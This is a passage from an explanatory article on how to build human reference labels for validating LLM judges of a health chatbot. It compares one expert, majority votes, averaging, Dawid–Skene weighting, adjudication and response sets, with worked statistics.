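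Drift also makes A's early labels unreliable. If 10 of the first 60 answers failed only because they didn't mention a doctor, and A now thinks they were fine, keeping those labels makes the pass rate for the 200 answers five points too low by A's current standard. The judge's developer would also find similar answers with opposite labels. Husain and Shankar's advice on this seems to have changed. According to *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (Bakshi, 2025), they taught in their course that disagreements between raters should lead to a better rubric, without changes to existing labels. In the current FAQ, they tell raters to relabel the affected examples.

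The EvalGen study can't show that one person handles drift better than a team, because it included no teams. Shankar and colleagues suggest majority voting as a possible remedy for inconsistent grades. They also doubt that more time would settle the criteria, since participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw. A small group that can change its rubric quickly might do as well as one person.

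Revising a standard does not necessarily improve it. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating chatbots became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds but not necessarily more accurate. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but tended to judge credibility more by the number of sources an answer listed than by whether those sources were genuine or relevant.

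### What one person can settle

Some of A's verdicts are about what the company wants, such as shorter answers, a warmer tone or more frequent advice to see a doctor. The company is entitled to make these choices, so it can delegate them to A. They may still be bad for its users, and Husain advises companies that rely on their leaders' judgement to check it regularly against user feedback. Other verdicts are about facts that don't depend on who labels the answer, such as whether a dose is safe for a child.

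Lovejoy's examples include both kinds of judgement. At Granola, which makes AI meeting notes, a former journalist wrote all the prompts and is still the main judge of quality. Lovejoy thinks this works partly because no meeting note is objectively perfect. Anterior reviews treatment requests for American health insurers, and Lovejoy says its decisions are either correct or incorrect on the medical evidence. He reviewed the outputs himself at first, then hired other clinicians to do so as the company took on more customers and more varied cases.

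*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines the phrase "rather than" in research papers. Two experienced researchers marked each use as legitimate or annoying, and they seldom agreed on which ones were annoying. This is an extreme case of taste, because no further fact would show that either of them was wrong. A journal that wanted a consistent style could adopt one editor's taste.

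Husain's guide says that what matters is the principal expert's satisfaction, without separating preferences from facts. That is a reasonable test for meeting notes, but on the health chatbot, an expert who learned an outdated dosing guideline would be satisfied with unsafe answers. A better rule would let A decide questions of style and policy but require evidence for medical claims, such as a current guideline, or a second clinician's opinion where the guideline is unclear. A could still fail every answer that recommends a disputed dose, and another clinician could accept that as a cautious policy while believing the dose is safe.

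A single label often mixes the two. If A fails an answer for "too little warning", A may prefer more caution, or the answer may have left out a dangerous symptom. A should state which in the written reasons, so that the company knows which verdicts someone else needs to check.

### Checking a lone rater's consistency

When two people label the same answers, careless or shifting verdicts show up as disagreements, but with one rater, nothing in the data reveals them. Chrome for Developers suggests that a single expert relabel a random 10% of the items a week later, without seeing the first labels. It says the rubric isn't stable if the two sets differ.

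How often people contradict themselves depends heavily on the task and the person. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one specialist labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents. When the same or nearly the same wording recurred weeks or months later, the specialist's decisions matched at least 99% of the time, though the paper notes that consistency is easiest with repeated wording. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person who sorted news stories by topic twice had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80 between the two rounds, compared with 0.93 for GPT-4o.

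Some raters are much less consistent. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) asked people from two labelling platforms to answer 25 questions, mostly about safety, for each of 990 chatbot conversations. They repeated the exercise four months later. Of the 19 people who took part both times, 11 contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Even if that person answered every question in both rounds, they changed 13% of their answers.

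The direction of the changes helps to explain them. If A changes about as many passes to fails as fails to passes, the likely causes are carelessness or answers close to the borderline. If nearly all the changes are from fail to pass, A has probably become more lenient. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, found a more unusual pattern when an expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments, labelled what each segment did in the story, and repeated the task months later. The reader cut the texts in much the same places both times but gave the segments different labels. The labels came in a similar order, but shifted one step earlier or later.

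A 10% check covers only 20 answers in the company's sample, which is too few to measure consistency well. If A changes one verdict in ten on average, there is about a one in eight chance that none of the 20 verdicts will change. If 18 of the 20 match, A's true rate of self-agreement could plausibly be from 68% to 99%.

Raters can also agree with themselves for bad reasons. A may remember some of the answers after only a week. One EvalGen participant twice gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. This makes a rater look more reliable while making the labels worse.

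*Correction as Annotation* acknowledges that even honest consistency doesn't show that another expert would agree. On matters of taste, a company can do without that agreement. But relabelling would miss a factual mistake that A makes in both rounds, such as following the old dosing guideline. Chrome for Developers also suggests having a second expert audit a small part of the first one's work, which could catch the mistake if the second expert knows the new guideline.

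## The case for combining several experts

People who favour panels assume that many questions have a true answer, such as whether a dose is safe for a child, and that experts can correct one another's mistakes as long as they don't make the same ones. Some researchers doubt that every item has one true label, but few would doubt that a question about a dose's safety has a true answer.

Chrome for Developers warns that a judge tuned on one expert's labels will inherit that person's biases. It recommends at least three experts, because with two, a company can see where they disagree but can't break a tie.

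### Why a majority can beat its members

Suppose A, B and C each judge 80% of the health answers correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right on 0.8³, or 51.2%, of the answers. Exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right on 89.6% of the answers, and with five such raters it would be right on 94.2%. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general argument in 1785.

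A majority vote can also be less accurate than a single rater. If three raters are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35% of the time. Even good raters can be this inaccurate on a particular kind of fault. If each of them notices a subtle dosing error 20% of the time, at least two of the three will notice it only about 10% of the time, so the vote finds fewer of these errors than one rater would. At least one of them notices it 49% of the time, so a company looking for rare, dangerous errors should follow up every flag, even if only one rater raised it.

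### Averaging scores

For scores on a scale, the formula given earlier for the ICC of an average, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), shows how much reliability improves as raters are added, where r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters. It is called the Spearman–Brown formula because Charles Spearman and William Brown published it separately in 1910.

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.30, the mean of three raters has a reliability of 0.56, the mean of five 0.68, and the mean of ten 0.81. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study that collected human ratings of meaning, explains this reliability as the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of that size. If the company hired another three people like the first three, the two sets of averages would correlate at about 0.56.

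Researchers also use the formula to decide how many raters to hire. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models make drawings, set a target reliability of at least 0.75, which requires 3(1 − r)/r raters, rounded up. That means seven raters if r is 0.30 and five if it is 0.39, the figure for creativity ratings in an earlier collection of drawings. Higher targets require more raters. *SCRIBE* estimated that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item when items were rated out of context and 25 to 29 when they were rated in context.

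The formula assumes that the extra raters are as reliable as the first ones and agree with them equally well. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to five automated judges from different providers and therefore treats the result as an upper bound. More seriously, the formula counts raters' shared mistakes as reliability, as do the agreement statistics.

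### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose each rater's error has variance v, and the errors of any two raters have correlation r. The average of n raters' errors then has variance:

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were unrelated, the variance would be v/n. Comparing the two gives the number of independent raters that the panel is worth:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In this formula r is the correlation between raters' errors, while in Spearman–Brown it is the correlation between their scores.

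| Raters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Upper limit | none | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Five raters whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent raters, and adding more raters with the same correlation can never raise that number above 2. Three raters whose errors correlate at 0.1 are worth 2.5. This is the formal argument for choosing experts from different fields. A pharmacist and an obstetrician had different training and see different patients, so they may miss different things.

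The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide for votes, but shared mistakes limit votes too. Suppose 10% of the health answers depend on a dosing guideline that has changed, and every rater learned the old version and gets all of those answers wrong. On the rest, the raters make unrelated mistakes and are right eight times in nine, so each is still right 80% of the time overall. A majority of three is then right 86.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% if all their mistakes were unrelated. For a majority of five, the figure is 89.0% instead of 94.2%. A panel of such raters can't do better than 90%, however large it is.

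*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this effect in automated judges. Nine language models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority label of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

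Kohli estimated that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters on three sets of this kind. Those figures are probably too high for a panel of experts. Kohli drew each label at random from everyone who rated the item, so the estimate can't reflect mistakes that a few people share because they trained together.

An expert from another field helps only if that person is competent on the item. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time and the third, a dermatologist asked about a drug interaction, guesses. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is also right 80% of the time, so the company is paying for two extra labels that make the result no more accurate than one competent rater's label.

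The experts' errors must also differ, and different backgrounds don't guarantee that. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 automated judges to check product labels, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller gap, and the three most similar pairs of judges came from different companies. Similarly, a pharmacist and a family doctor who consult the same reference book will repeat its mistakes. To check whether experts' errors overlap, the company needs a set of answers whose correct labels it has confirmed in some other way, because raters can agree through shared error as well as shared knowledge. In Kohli's data, the estimate stabilized after about 200 items.

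A judge can also share the panel's mistakes. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which the human labels are right 90% of the time. A perfect classifier would score 90% against them. A classifier that is right only 80% of the time would also score 90% if it repeated every human mistake and made its own on another 10% of the items.

### Votes, averages and weights

The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote. A, B and C gave the same label to 130 of the 200 health answers and split on the other 70, and 140 passed by majority vote. An odd number of raters prevents ties on pass-or-fail labels, but with three categories, three raters can each pick a different one. A vote also treats a 2–1 split like a unanimous verdict. Chrome for Developers has experts revise the rubric until their kappa reaches 0.61 before taking the majority, so that the vote doesn't hide a vague rule.

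A mean preserves more of the raters' disagreement than a majority vote does. If three raters give an answer 7, 7 and 2 out of 10, the mean is 5.3. With a pass mark of 6, the answer fails, although two of the three would have passed it. That is a good outcome if the third rater spotted a missing warning, but a bad one if they misread the question. Means are also unfair when different people score different items, because answers that went to lenient raters get higher marks.

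Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to give better raters more influence without knowing the true labels. For pass-or-fail labels, the analyst starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate how often each rater passes good answers and fails bad ones. The analyst then uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is bad, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

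The recalculation uses Bayes' theorem:

probability that the answer is bad = bF / (bF + gG)

Here b and g are the shares of bad and good answers. F is the chance that the raters would give this set of labels to a bad answer, and G is the chance that they would give it to a good one. Suppose 70% of answers are good, a specialist is right 95% of the time, and two other raters are each right 70% of the time. The specialist fails an answer that the other two pass. F is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.0855, and G is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.0245. The probability that the answer is bad is then 60%, so the model's label matches the specialist's rather than the majority's.

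For each item, the model produces a probability for every possible label as well as a single label. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalysed the data from the 1979 paper, in which five anaesthetists graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. The model was almost certain of the grade for 40 of the patients. For one of the other five, it gave a 60% probability to one grade and 40% to the next, which a single label would have hidden.

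The company would need at least three raters to use this method, unless it already knew something about their accuracy. Labels from A and B alone form a two-by-two table with three independent numbers, but the model has to estimate five: the share of good answers and two rates for each rater.

Adding raters doesn't correct shared mistakes, because the model treats raters' errors as independent once the true answer is fixed. If A and B both follow the old guideline and C follows the new one, the model will tend to rate C as inaccurate. On Kohli's sentence pairs, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a plain vote.

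Simpler weighting schemes can have the same fault. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes one in which each rater starts with a weight of 1, gains 0.1 for each vote that matches the weighted result and loses 0.1 for each that doesn't, up to a maximum of 2. Anyone who agrees with the result more often than not moves towards the maximum, so most raters end up with about the same weight. A specialist who was often right when the others were wrong would lose influence. A company can avoid this by setting the weights from answers it has checked independently.

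### Discussion until agreement

The most expensive method is adjudication, in which raters label the items separately and then settle their disagreements by discussion or by asking an arbiter. The best-known comparison with voting comes from medicine. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade from photographs of the retina on a five-point scale. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs on their own, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed. Three ophthalmologists, who took no part in the discussion, graded the same photographs.

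The consensus grade was "moderate" or worse for 210 photographs. The table shows the share of these that each kind of grader had found.

| | Single graders | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists | 74.4% to 82.1% | 88.1% |
| Ophthalmologists | 74.9% to 76.4% | 83.8% |

The specialists' majority vote missed 25 of the 210 cases (11.9%), which were identified only in discussion. False alarms were rare. Each specialist correctly rated about 99% of milder or healthy cases below "moderate", a measure called specificity.

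The specialists' result is partly circular because the same three people set the reference, so the consensus would tend to match their majority even if discussion had added nothing. The ophthalmologists are a fairer test of voting. Three independent graders who each find about 75.5% of cases would find 85% by majority. The ophthalmologists' majority found 83.8%, so their votes were nearly as useful on this task as independent ones. The study is weaker evidence for the value of discussion, because nobody checked the final consensus against another panel. Krause and colleagues suggest comparing different adjudication groups as a next step.

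The specialists' reasons for disagreeing do suggest that discussion corrected real errors. Dust on the lens can look like a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, an early sign of the disease, and the graders learned to recognise the dust. They also discovered that, for a related condition called macular edema, some of them had counted deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina, while the study's rule was one. A vote would have adopted whichever rule more of them used.

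The choice of reference also affected how much an automated grader seemed to improve. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an older model scored 0.952 against the specialists' majority vote and 0.942 against their consensus. The improved model scored 0.986 against both, so its gain looked about 30% larger against the consensus. The researchers trained the improved model on more than 1.6 million ordinary labels but tuned it using consensus labels for only 3,737 images. A small calibration sample plays a similar role for an LLM judge.

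### Adjudicating chatbot answers

Small teams already use this method to check automated judges. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) had two people each make 448 pass-or-fail judgements about chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. The two people agreed with a kappa of 0.80 and reviewed their disagreements together. The best of three automated judges reached a kappa of 0.75 with the agreed labels, and a majority vote of all three reached 0.74.

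*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) is a larger study of chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers looked for factual errors in 1,741 short sections containing claims, and OpenAI's GPT-5 then checked the same sections. When the first readers disagreed with one another or with GPT-5, the section usually went to new reviewers, who were medical experts and professional fact-checkers and could read the earlier comments.

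On average, a first reader caught only about 20% of the errors that the reviewers later confirmed, and all three groups did poorly. The first readers unanimously found an error in only six sections. If the researchers had kept only the sections on which the first readers agreed, GPT-5 would have looked useless, because just 2% of its alarms matched a human label, compared with 90% when the reviewers' labels were used.

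That 90% probably overstates GPT-5's performance. The reviewers had read its comments before giving their final labels, and new runs whose output they hadn't reviewed scored lower. The true number of errors may also be higher, because few sections that everyone had passed went to review. But the low detection rate is strong evidence against relying on votes to find errors. If most readers overlook an error, most votes will be for "no error", and adding similar readers won't change that. Instead of taking a vote, the researchers collected possible errors from every source, then asked someone to check each one.

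The reviewers also disagreed at times. Pairs of medical experts gave the same verdict on 81% of the sections they both reviewed, and pairs of fact-checkers did so on 67%. Most sections had a verdict from only one reviewer of each kind, so adjudication often replaced several hurried opinions with a single careful one.

### Senior voices and outvoted specialists

One objection to discussion is that the most senior or confident person may win whether or not they are right. The retinopathy study can't rule this out. One specialist's first grades were much closer to the final consensus than the other two's (weighted kappa of 0.91, against 0.82 and 0.80). That specialist may have been the best grader or the most persuasive one, and either would explain the higher kappa.

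Some projects have a senior expert settle disagreements. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two people answered each question about a cancer patient's records, and a senior haematologist resolved every disagreement. This is quick and makes one person accountable, but on contested items the reference is again a single expert's opinion. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people discussed possible errors in AI outputs, and the researchers counted it as consensus if one adopted the other's view. The person who changed their view may have been persuaded by evidence or may simply have given in.

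A company can reduce the risk by having everyone label alone first and saving those labels. Raters can then exchange anonymous written reasons, citing a source for any medical claim. Anyone who changes a label should record why. Cecil and Freedman warn that a comment can be convincing but wrong, so anonymity alone isn't enough. The best test is to give some of the contested answers to a second panel that hasn't seen the first panel's labels. If the two panels often settle on different labels, the discussions are producing agreement without much accuracy.

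Voting carries the opposite risk, that two weaker raters overrule a better one. In the earlier example, the specialist is right 95% of the time and the other two 70%. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is right only 89% of the time, so the company would do better to use the specialist alone. But it has to know who the specialist is, and for a chatbot that covers all of medicine, that changes from question to question. The company could let the pharmacist decide questions about doses and the obstetrician questions about pregnancy, and keep the vote for questions all its raters are equally qualified to answer.

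The choice is harder when nobody has established which expert is best. Pullin and colleagues describe five dentists who looked for decay in X-rays of several thousand teeth. On 789 of the teeth, only the fifth dentist saw decay. A majority vote would label all 789 healthy. Dawid and Skene's model estimated that the first four dentists were very accurate on healthy teeth but missed some decay, and that the fifth was much more accurate on decayed teeth than on healthy ones. These estimates come only from how the dentists' labels overlapped, so they can't replace examining the teeth.

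A majority vote would pass the 40 answers that only one of the health company's three professionals failed. The company could instead read the professionals' reasons and look up any claim about safety. Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against the true answer when it is available, such as a biopsy result for a suspected tumour. The current guideline is a better authority on a disputed dose than a two-to-one vote.

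## The case for keeping the disagreement

A current guideline can settle whether a dose is safe, but may not settle whether an answer about mild back pain should tell the user to see a doctor. Suppose A passes an answer that leaves this advice out, B fails it, and each can cite a line in the rubric. If the company adopts A's label, or asks a third professional to break the tie, its reference label will be "pass" or "fail" and will no longer show that both judgments were defensible.

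### Perspectivism

The idea of keeping such disagreements comes from research on annotation, the labelling of text to train and test language software. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their paper on rating indeterminacy, describes a "perspectivist turn" in this field. Perspectivists think many labelling tasks have no single right answer and treat disagreement as information to preserve in training and testing.

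*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs* (2024) cites studies in which people from different cultural or demographic backgrounds rated toxicity, hate speech and stereotyping differently. If a company combines everyone's ratings into one label, it can overlook a group whose members are regularly outvoted.

Keeping the labels separate doesn't have to make a system worse at predicting the majority view. Resnick and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Davani and colleagues trained models to predict each annotator's labels individually. These models predicted the combined label at least as well as models trained on majority votes. They also tended to be less certain about items that annotators disagreed on.

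### Forced choices and response sets

Most calibration samples use forced choice, where a rater must pick one label even if several seem reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a response set of every label the rater considers reasonable. On a pass-or-fail task, a rater can mark "pass", "fail" or both. Guerdan and colleagues call it "rating indeterminacy" when more than one label is reasonable for an item, whether because the item lacks context, the rubric is vague or people disagree about what matters.

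A developer can combine either kind of label in two ways. Hard aggregation of forced choices keeps only the most common label, while soft aggregation keeps each label's share, such as 60% pass and 40% fail. For response sets, soft aggregation records the share of raters who marked each label. These shares can add up to more than 100% because a rater can mark more than one label.

Suppose two groups of ten professionals assess the same answer. In the second group, eight would accept either verdict, and they split evenly when they have to choose one.

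| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "pass" is reasonable | 6 | 2 |
| Only "fail" is reasonable | 4 | 0 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 8 |
| Forced choices | 6 pass, 4 fail | 6 pass, 4 fail |
| Share who mark "pass" as reasonable | 60% | 100% |
| Share who mark "fail" as reasonable | 40% | 80% |

Both groups made the same forced choices, so each gets a hard label of "pass" and a soft label of 60–40. But four people in group 1 think the answer is unacceptable, and nobody in group 2 does. If the company sends out only answers that at least 90% of professionals could accept, it would block this one if it used group 1's labels and send it if it used group 2's.

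Hiring more raters wouldn't solve this, because two much larger groups could also give identical forced choices for different reasons. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, when raters can find more than one label reasonable, infinitely many patterns of response sets fit the same forced choices.

### How forced choice can pick the wrong judge

People and language models can agree about which labels are reasonable but still choose differently when they have to pick one. Suppose the company's experts agree that, out of 100 answers, 40 can only pass, 30 can only fail and 30 could pass or fail. When forced to choose, they cautiously fail all 30 of the last group.

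Judge X has the same response sets as the experts, but it passes an answer whenever a pass is reasonable. Judge Y wrongly treats a fail as the only reasonable rating for ten of the 40 good answers. Its other response sets match the experts', and like them it fails any answer for which both ratings are reasonable.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Same forced choice as the experts | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
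| Same response set as the experts | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

A company that compares forced choices would pick Y, although X evaluates the answers better. If the company then held back every answer that could reasonably fail, X's response sets would match the experts' decision on all 100 answers, while Y's would block ten good ones.

X is better than Y only if the company also asks the judge for response sets in everyday use. If the company asked for a single verdict instead, X would pass all 30 borderline answers, and Y would be the better choice.

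### What the experiments found

In the published version of their study, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. That is the largest gap they report, so the typical gap is smaller.

In the earlier version, "worse" refers to how often each judge would make the same decision as human raters about whether to block an output, and how accurately it would estimate the share of outputs with a given quality. The tasks covered qualities such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity.

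Language models differed widely in how they handled borderline cases. When a model had labelled a summary "not fluent", the chance that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across models. In an example from their software's documentation, Guerdan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but ranked only fourth by agreement with forced choices.

The evidence about human raters is weaker. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate their response sets. They varied the chance that a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, using the range they had found in language models. The experiments are good evidence that forced choice can lead to selecting a poor judge, but they can't establish how often this happens with real raters.

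The simulation also assumes that all raters who find both labels reasonable are equally likely to choose "pass". That may not be true of A and B, since A is more lenient. They labelled 50 health answers differently. This might be because they have completely different standards, or because they both find either label reasonable for most of those answers and differ only in which one they choose when in doubt. The company could find out by asking both raters for response sets on those 50 answers. If their sets overlapped on 30, A and B would have only 20 real disagreements to discuss.

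According to Guerdan and colleagues, response sets could take longer to collect than forced choices when there are many possible labels, but could be quicker on pass-or-fail tasks, because raters don't have to agonise over close calls. A company that already has forced choices may need only about 100 items labelled both ways to estimate the response sets for the rest. In the simulations, this worked almost as well as having all the response sets.

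A simpler option is to add a third label, such as "either", and tell raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. Husain and Shankar's objection to five-point scales could apply here, since raters might use "either" to avoid hard decisions. But Guerdan and colleagues argue that forcing a choice only hides the uncertainty. The company could discourage evasion by asking raters who choose "either" to write a reason for each verdict.

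### Scoring against one rater at a time

To keep the disagreement in ordinary forced-choice labels, Resnick and colleagues advise scoring a system against each rater separately and then averaging the scores, instead of combining the labels first. In their opening example, a company tests a content moderation model against a majority vote and finds that it's only 80% accurate. Under that measure, missing a comment that 90% of raters would flag counts the same as missing one that 60% would flag.

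Their advice depends on two properties of the task. Objectivity means that each item has a correct label, and "equanimity" means that a mistake does the same harm whether the item is obvious or borderline. A missed tumour is equally harmful to the patient however hard it was to see, but a hospital may face more legal risk for missing one that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that 60% would have caught.

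| | All mistakes equally bad | Obvious mistakes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Items have a correct label | Score against the correct label; without it, no method has a theoretical guarantee | Score against each rater and average |
| Items have no single correct label | Score against each rater and average | Score against each rater and average |

Some tasks could go in either row. A platform might think every post is either "dehumanising" or not under its policy, in which case disagreement means a post is hard to judge. It might instead think a post is more dehumanising if more people find it so.

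### Why averaging works and voting can fail

For cases where no one's view is more correct than anyone else's, Resnick and colleagues define the value of a verdict as the share of the relevant population that agrees with it. If a share s would pass an answer, a pass is worth s and a fail is worth 1 − s.

Suppose we pick one person at random and give the judge 1 point if that person agrees with its verdict and 0 if not. The expected score is s if the judge passes the answer and 1 − s if the judge fails it, which in each case is exactly the value of the verdict. The same is true of an average over many answers, so scoring against one random rater per answer is unbiased, meaning it gives the right result on average. Scoring against several raters separately and averaging the results is also unbiased, and less noisy.

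Majority votes don't have this property, because they exaggerate the more popular view. Suppose 60% of professionals would pass each answer, and a judge passes everything. Its true value is 60%, but it would score 64.8% on average against the majority vote of three random professionals, 68.3% against that of five, and nearly 100% against that of a very large panel.

This bias can also change which judge looks better. Suppose that, of 200 answers, 100 are clear ones on which 95% of professionals would give the same label, and 100 are ones on which they would split 60–40. Judge V gives the majority label on all 100 clear answers and 50 of the split ones. Judge W gives it on 90 clear answers and 70 split ones.

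| Scored against | Judge V | Judge W |
|---|---|---|
| One random professional per answer | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| Majority of three | 74.6% | 72.7% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 75% | 80% |

Nearly everyone would object to W's ten mistakes on the clear answers. V's extra mistakes on the split answers matter less, because 40% of professionals agree with each of them. Majority voting by a very large panel counts all these mistakes equally and ranks W first. A panel of three still ranks V first here, but Resnick and colleagues prove that, for a panel of any size, majority voting reverses the correct order on some sets of items.

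### Why this doesn't justify a single fixed rater

Scoring against one rater at a time doesn't justify appointing one fixed expert, because the proof requires raters drawn at random from the population whose views matter. On the second month's health answers, a judge that passed everything would score 80% against A and 65% against B. If half of all professionals label like A and half like B, the correct score is 72.5%. The company wouldn't get this figure from A or B alone, however many answers they labelled.

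If the company can afford only one label per answer, it could divide the answers at random among many professionals. It would still need to choose the right group of professionals. Resnick and colleagues cite a study in which algorithms that scored well against labels from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, could score worse against labels from other groups.

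The proof also assumes that each label is the rater's real judgement. A rater who clicks the wrong button or skims a long answer adds noise, which can bias the score.

Even with suitable raters, the average can't help the company choose a judge for answers on which A and B disagree. Any pass-or-fail verdict on one of those 50 answers matches either A or B, but not both. Every judge therefore gets the same credit for those answers, so only the other 150 can affect the ranking.

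### When there is a correct answer

If items do have correct labels and all mistakes are equally bad, raters' labels can be a poor substitute for the correct ones. In one calculation by Resnick and colleagues, half the items are positive, and raters are right on 80% of the positive items and 70% of the negative ones, which gives a kappa of 0.25. A classifier that is right 99% of the time would score only 74% against a single rater and 88% against the majority of five. With more reliable raters, whose kappa is 0.82, it would still score only 94% against one of them.

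A larger panel usually brings scores closer to the truth, but it doesn't always rank systems better. Resnick and colleagues construct a case in which one classifier is right 74% of the time and another 64%. The better classifier scores higher against a single rater's labels (61.5% to 61.4%) but lower against the majority label of three raters (63.1% to 63.3%), even though the majority brings both scores closer to the truth. These gaps are far too small to detect in a sample of 200 answers, so the example is only weak evidence against using a larger panel, but it is a reason not to assume that a larger panel must be better.

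Resnick and colleagues think that companies will seldom lack a sound method. In their view, people can usually establish objective facts eventually, at least for some items, and obvious errors usually do more harm than borderline ones. The second claim is doubtful for health advice, because a subtle dosing error can hurt a patient as badly as an obvious one, and the patient is less likely to notice it.

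Averaging over raters can reward a judge for missing errors that most raters miss. Suppose only one reader in five would notice an error in an answer, which is about the detection rate in Cecil and Freedman's study. A judge that correctly fails the answer would agree with 20% of those readers on average, while a judge that overlooks the error would agree with 80%. This is another reason to check factual claims separately.

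### Turning disagreement into a decision

The chatbot still has to send an answer or hold it back, so someone has to turn a 60–40 split into a decision. A critic could say that keeping the disagreement only postpones a choice that one expert or a majority vote would have settled immediately.

Guerdan and colleagues answer this by having the company set a threshold, the share of raters who must mark a label as reasonable before it counts. They consider the threshold a policy choice, and it can depend on how serious a mistake would be. For safety, the company might fail an answer if more than 10% of professionals would find a fail reasonable. For tone, it might require more than 50%.

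The same idea works with forced choices. The table applies it to the 200 health answers that A, B and C all labelled.

| Passes needed from three professionals | Answers that pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 100 | 50% |
| At least two | 140 | 70% |
| At least one | 170 | 85% |

A majority vote is one of these thresholds, and a company that uses it by default may never consider the others. With an explicit threshold, people can argue about how much risk to accept without arguing about each answer. A single accountable person, such as the "benevolent dictator" that Husain and Shankar recommend, could set the threshold and explain it without changing the raters' labels. If the company later changes its policy, it can apply a new threshold to the same labels.

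A threshold also gives each answer one final status, which the company needs if it wants to correct the judge's overall pass rate with a formula like Rogan and Gladen's. The corrected rate depends on the threshold, so the company should report them together.

However, a threshold can discard a specialist's judgment, just as a majority vote can. If a pharmacist is the only one of ten professionals to notice a dangerous drug interaction, a rule that requires more than 10% of them to flag a problem would exclude the warning.

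### Whose views a panel of three represents

Three people are too few to show what share of professionals would fail an answer. If they split 2–1 in favor of passing it, the true share who would fail it could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 91%, even if the three were a random sample of professionals. Unanimity is also weak evidence of a consensus. If 20% of professionals would fail an answer, a random panel of three has a 51% chance of including none of them.

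A panel of three also can't apply a 10% threshold, because the share of raters who choose a given label can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* similarly concludes that the usual three to five raters per item are not enough.

Small panels are less of a problem for a judge's average score over the whole sample. If each answer goes to a different random panel, much of the chance variation cancels out over 200 answers. But if A, B and C label every answer, their personal leniency affects the whole sample, and the company has no statistical basis for extending the result from those three people to their profession.

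The company also has to decide whose views it wants to represent. Guerdan and colleagues say that this population could be all of a system's users in a region, a demographic group or a set of experts such as licensed radiologists. The health company might want clinicians' views on how much risk is acceptable and patients' views on whether an answer is clear or reassuring. Even if three clinicians agree, they can't supply the patients' views.

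If two groups tend to label outputs differently, combining their labels can hide a judge's poor performance for the smaller group. Suppose the larger group makes up 90% of users and the smaller 10%, and a judge agrees with 85% of the larger group's labels but only 45% of the smaller group's. Its average agreement is 81%. Resnick and colleagues suggest scoring a system separately for each group, which requires enough raters from both.

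## Why experts disagree, and whether a mix of fields helps

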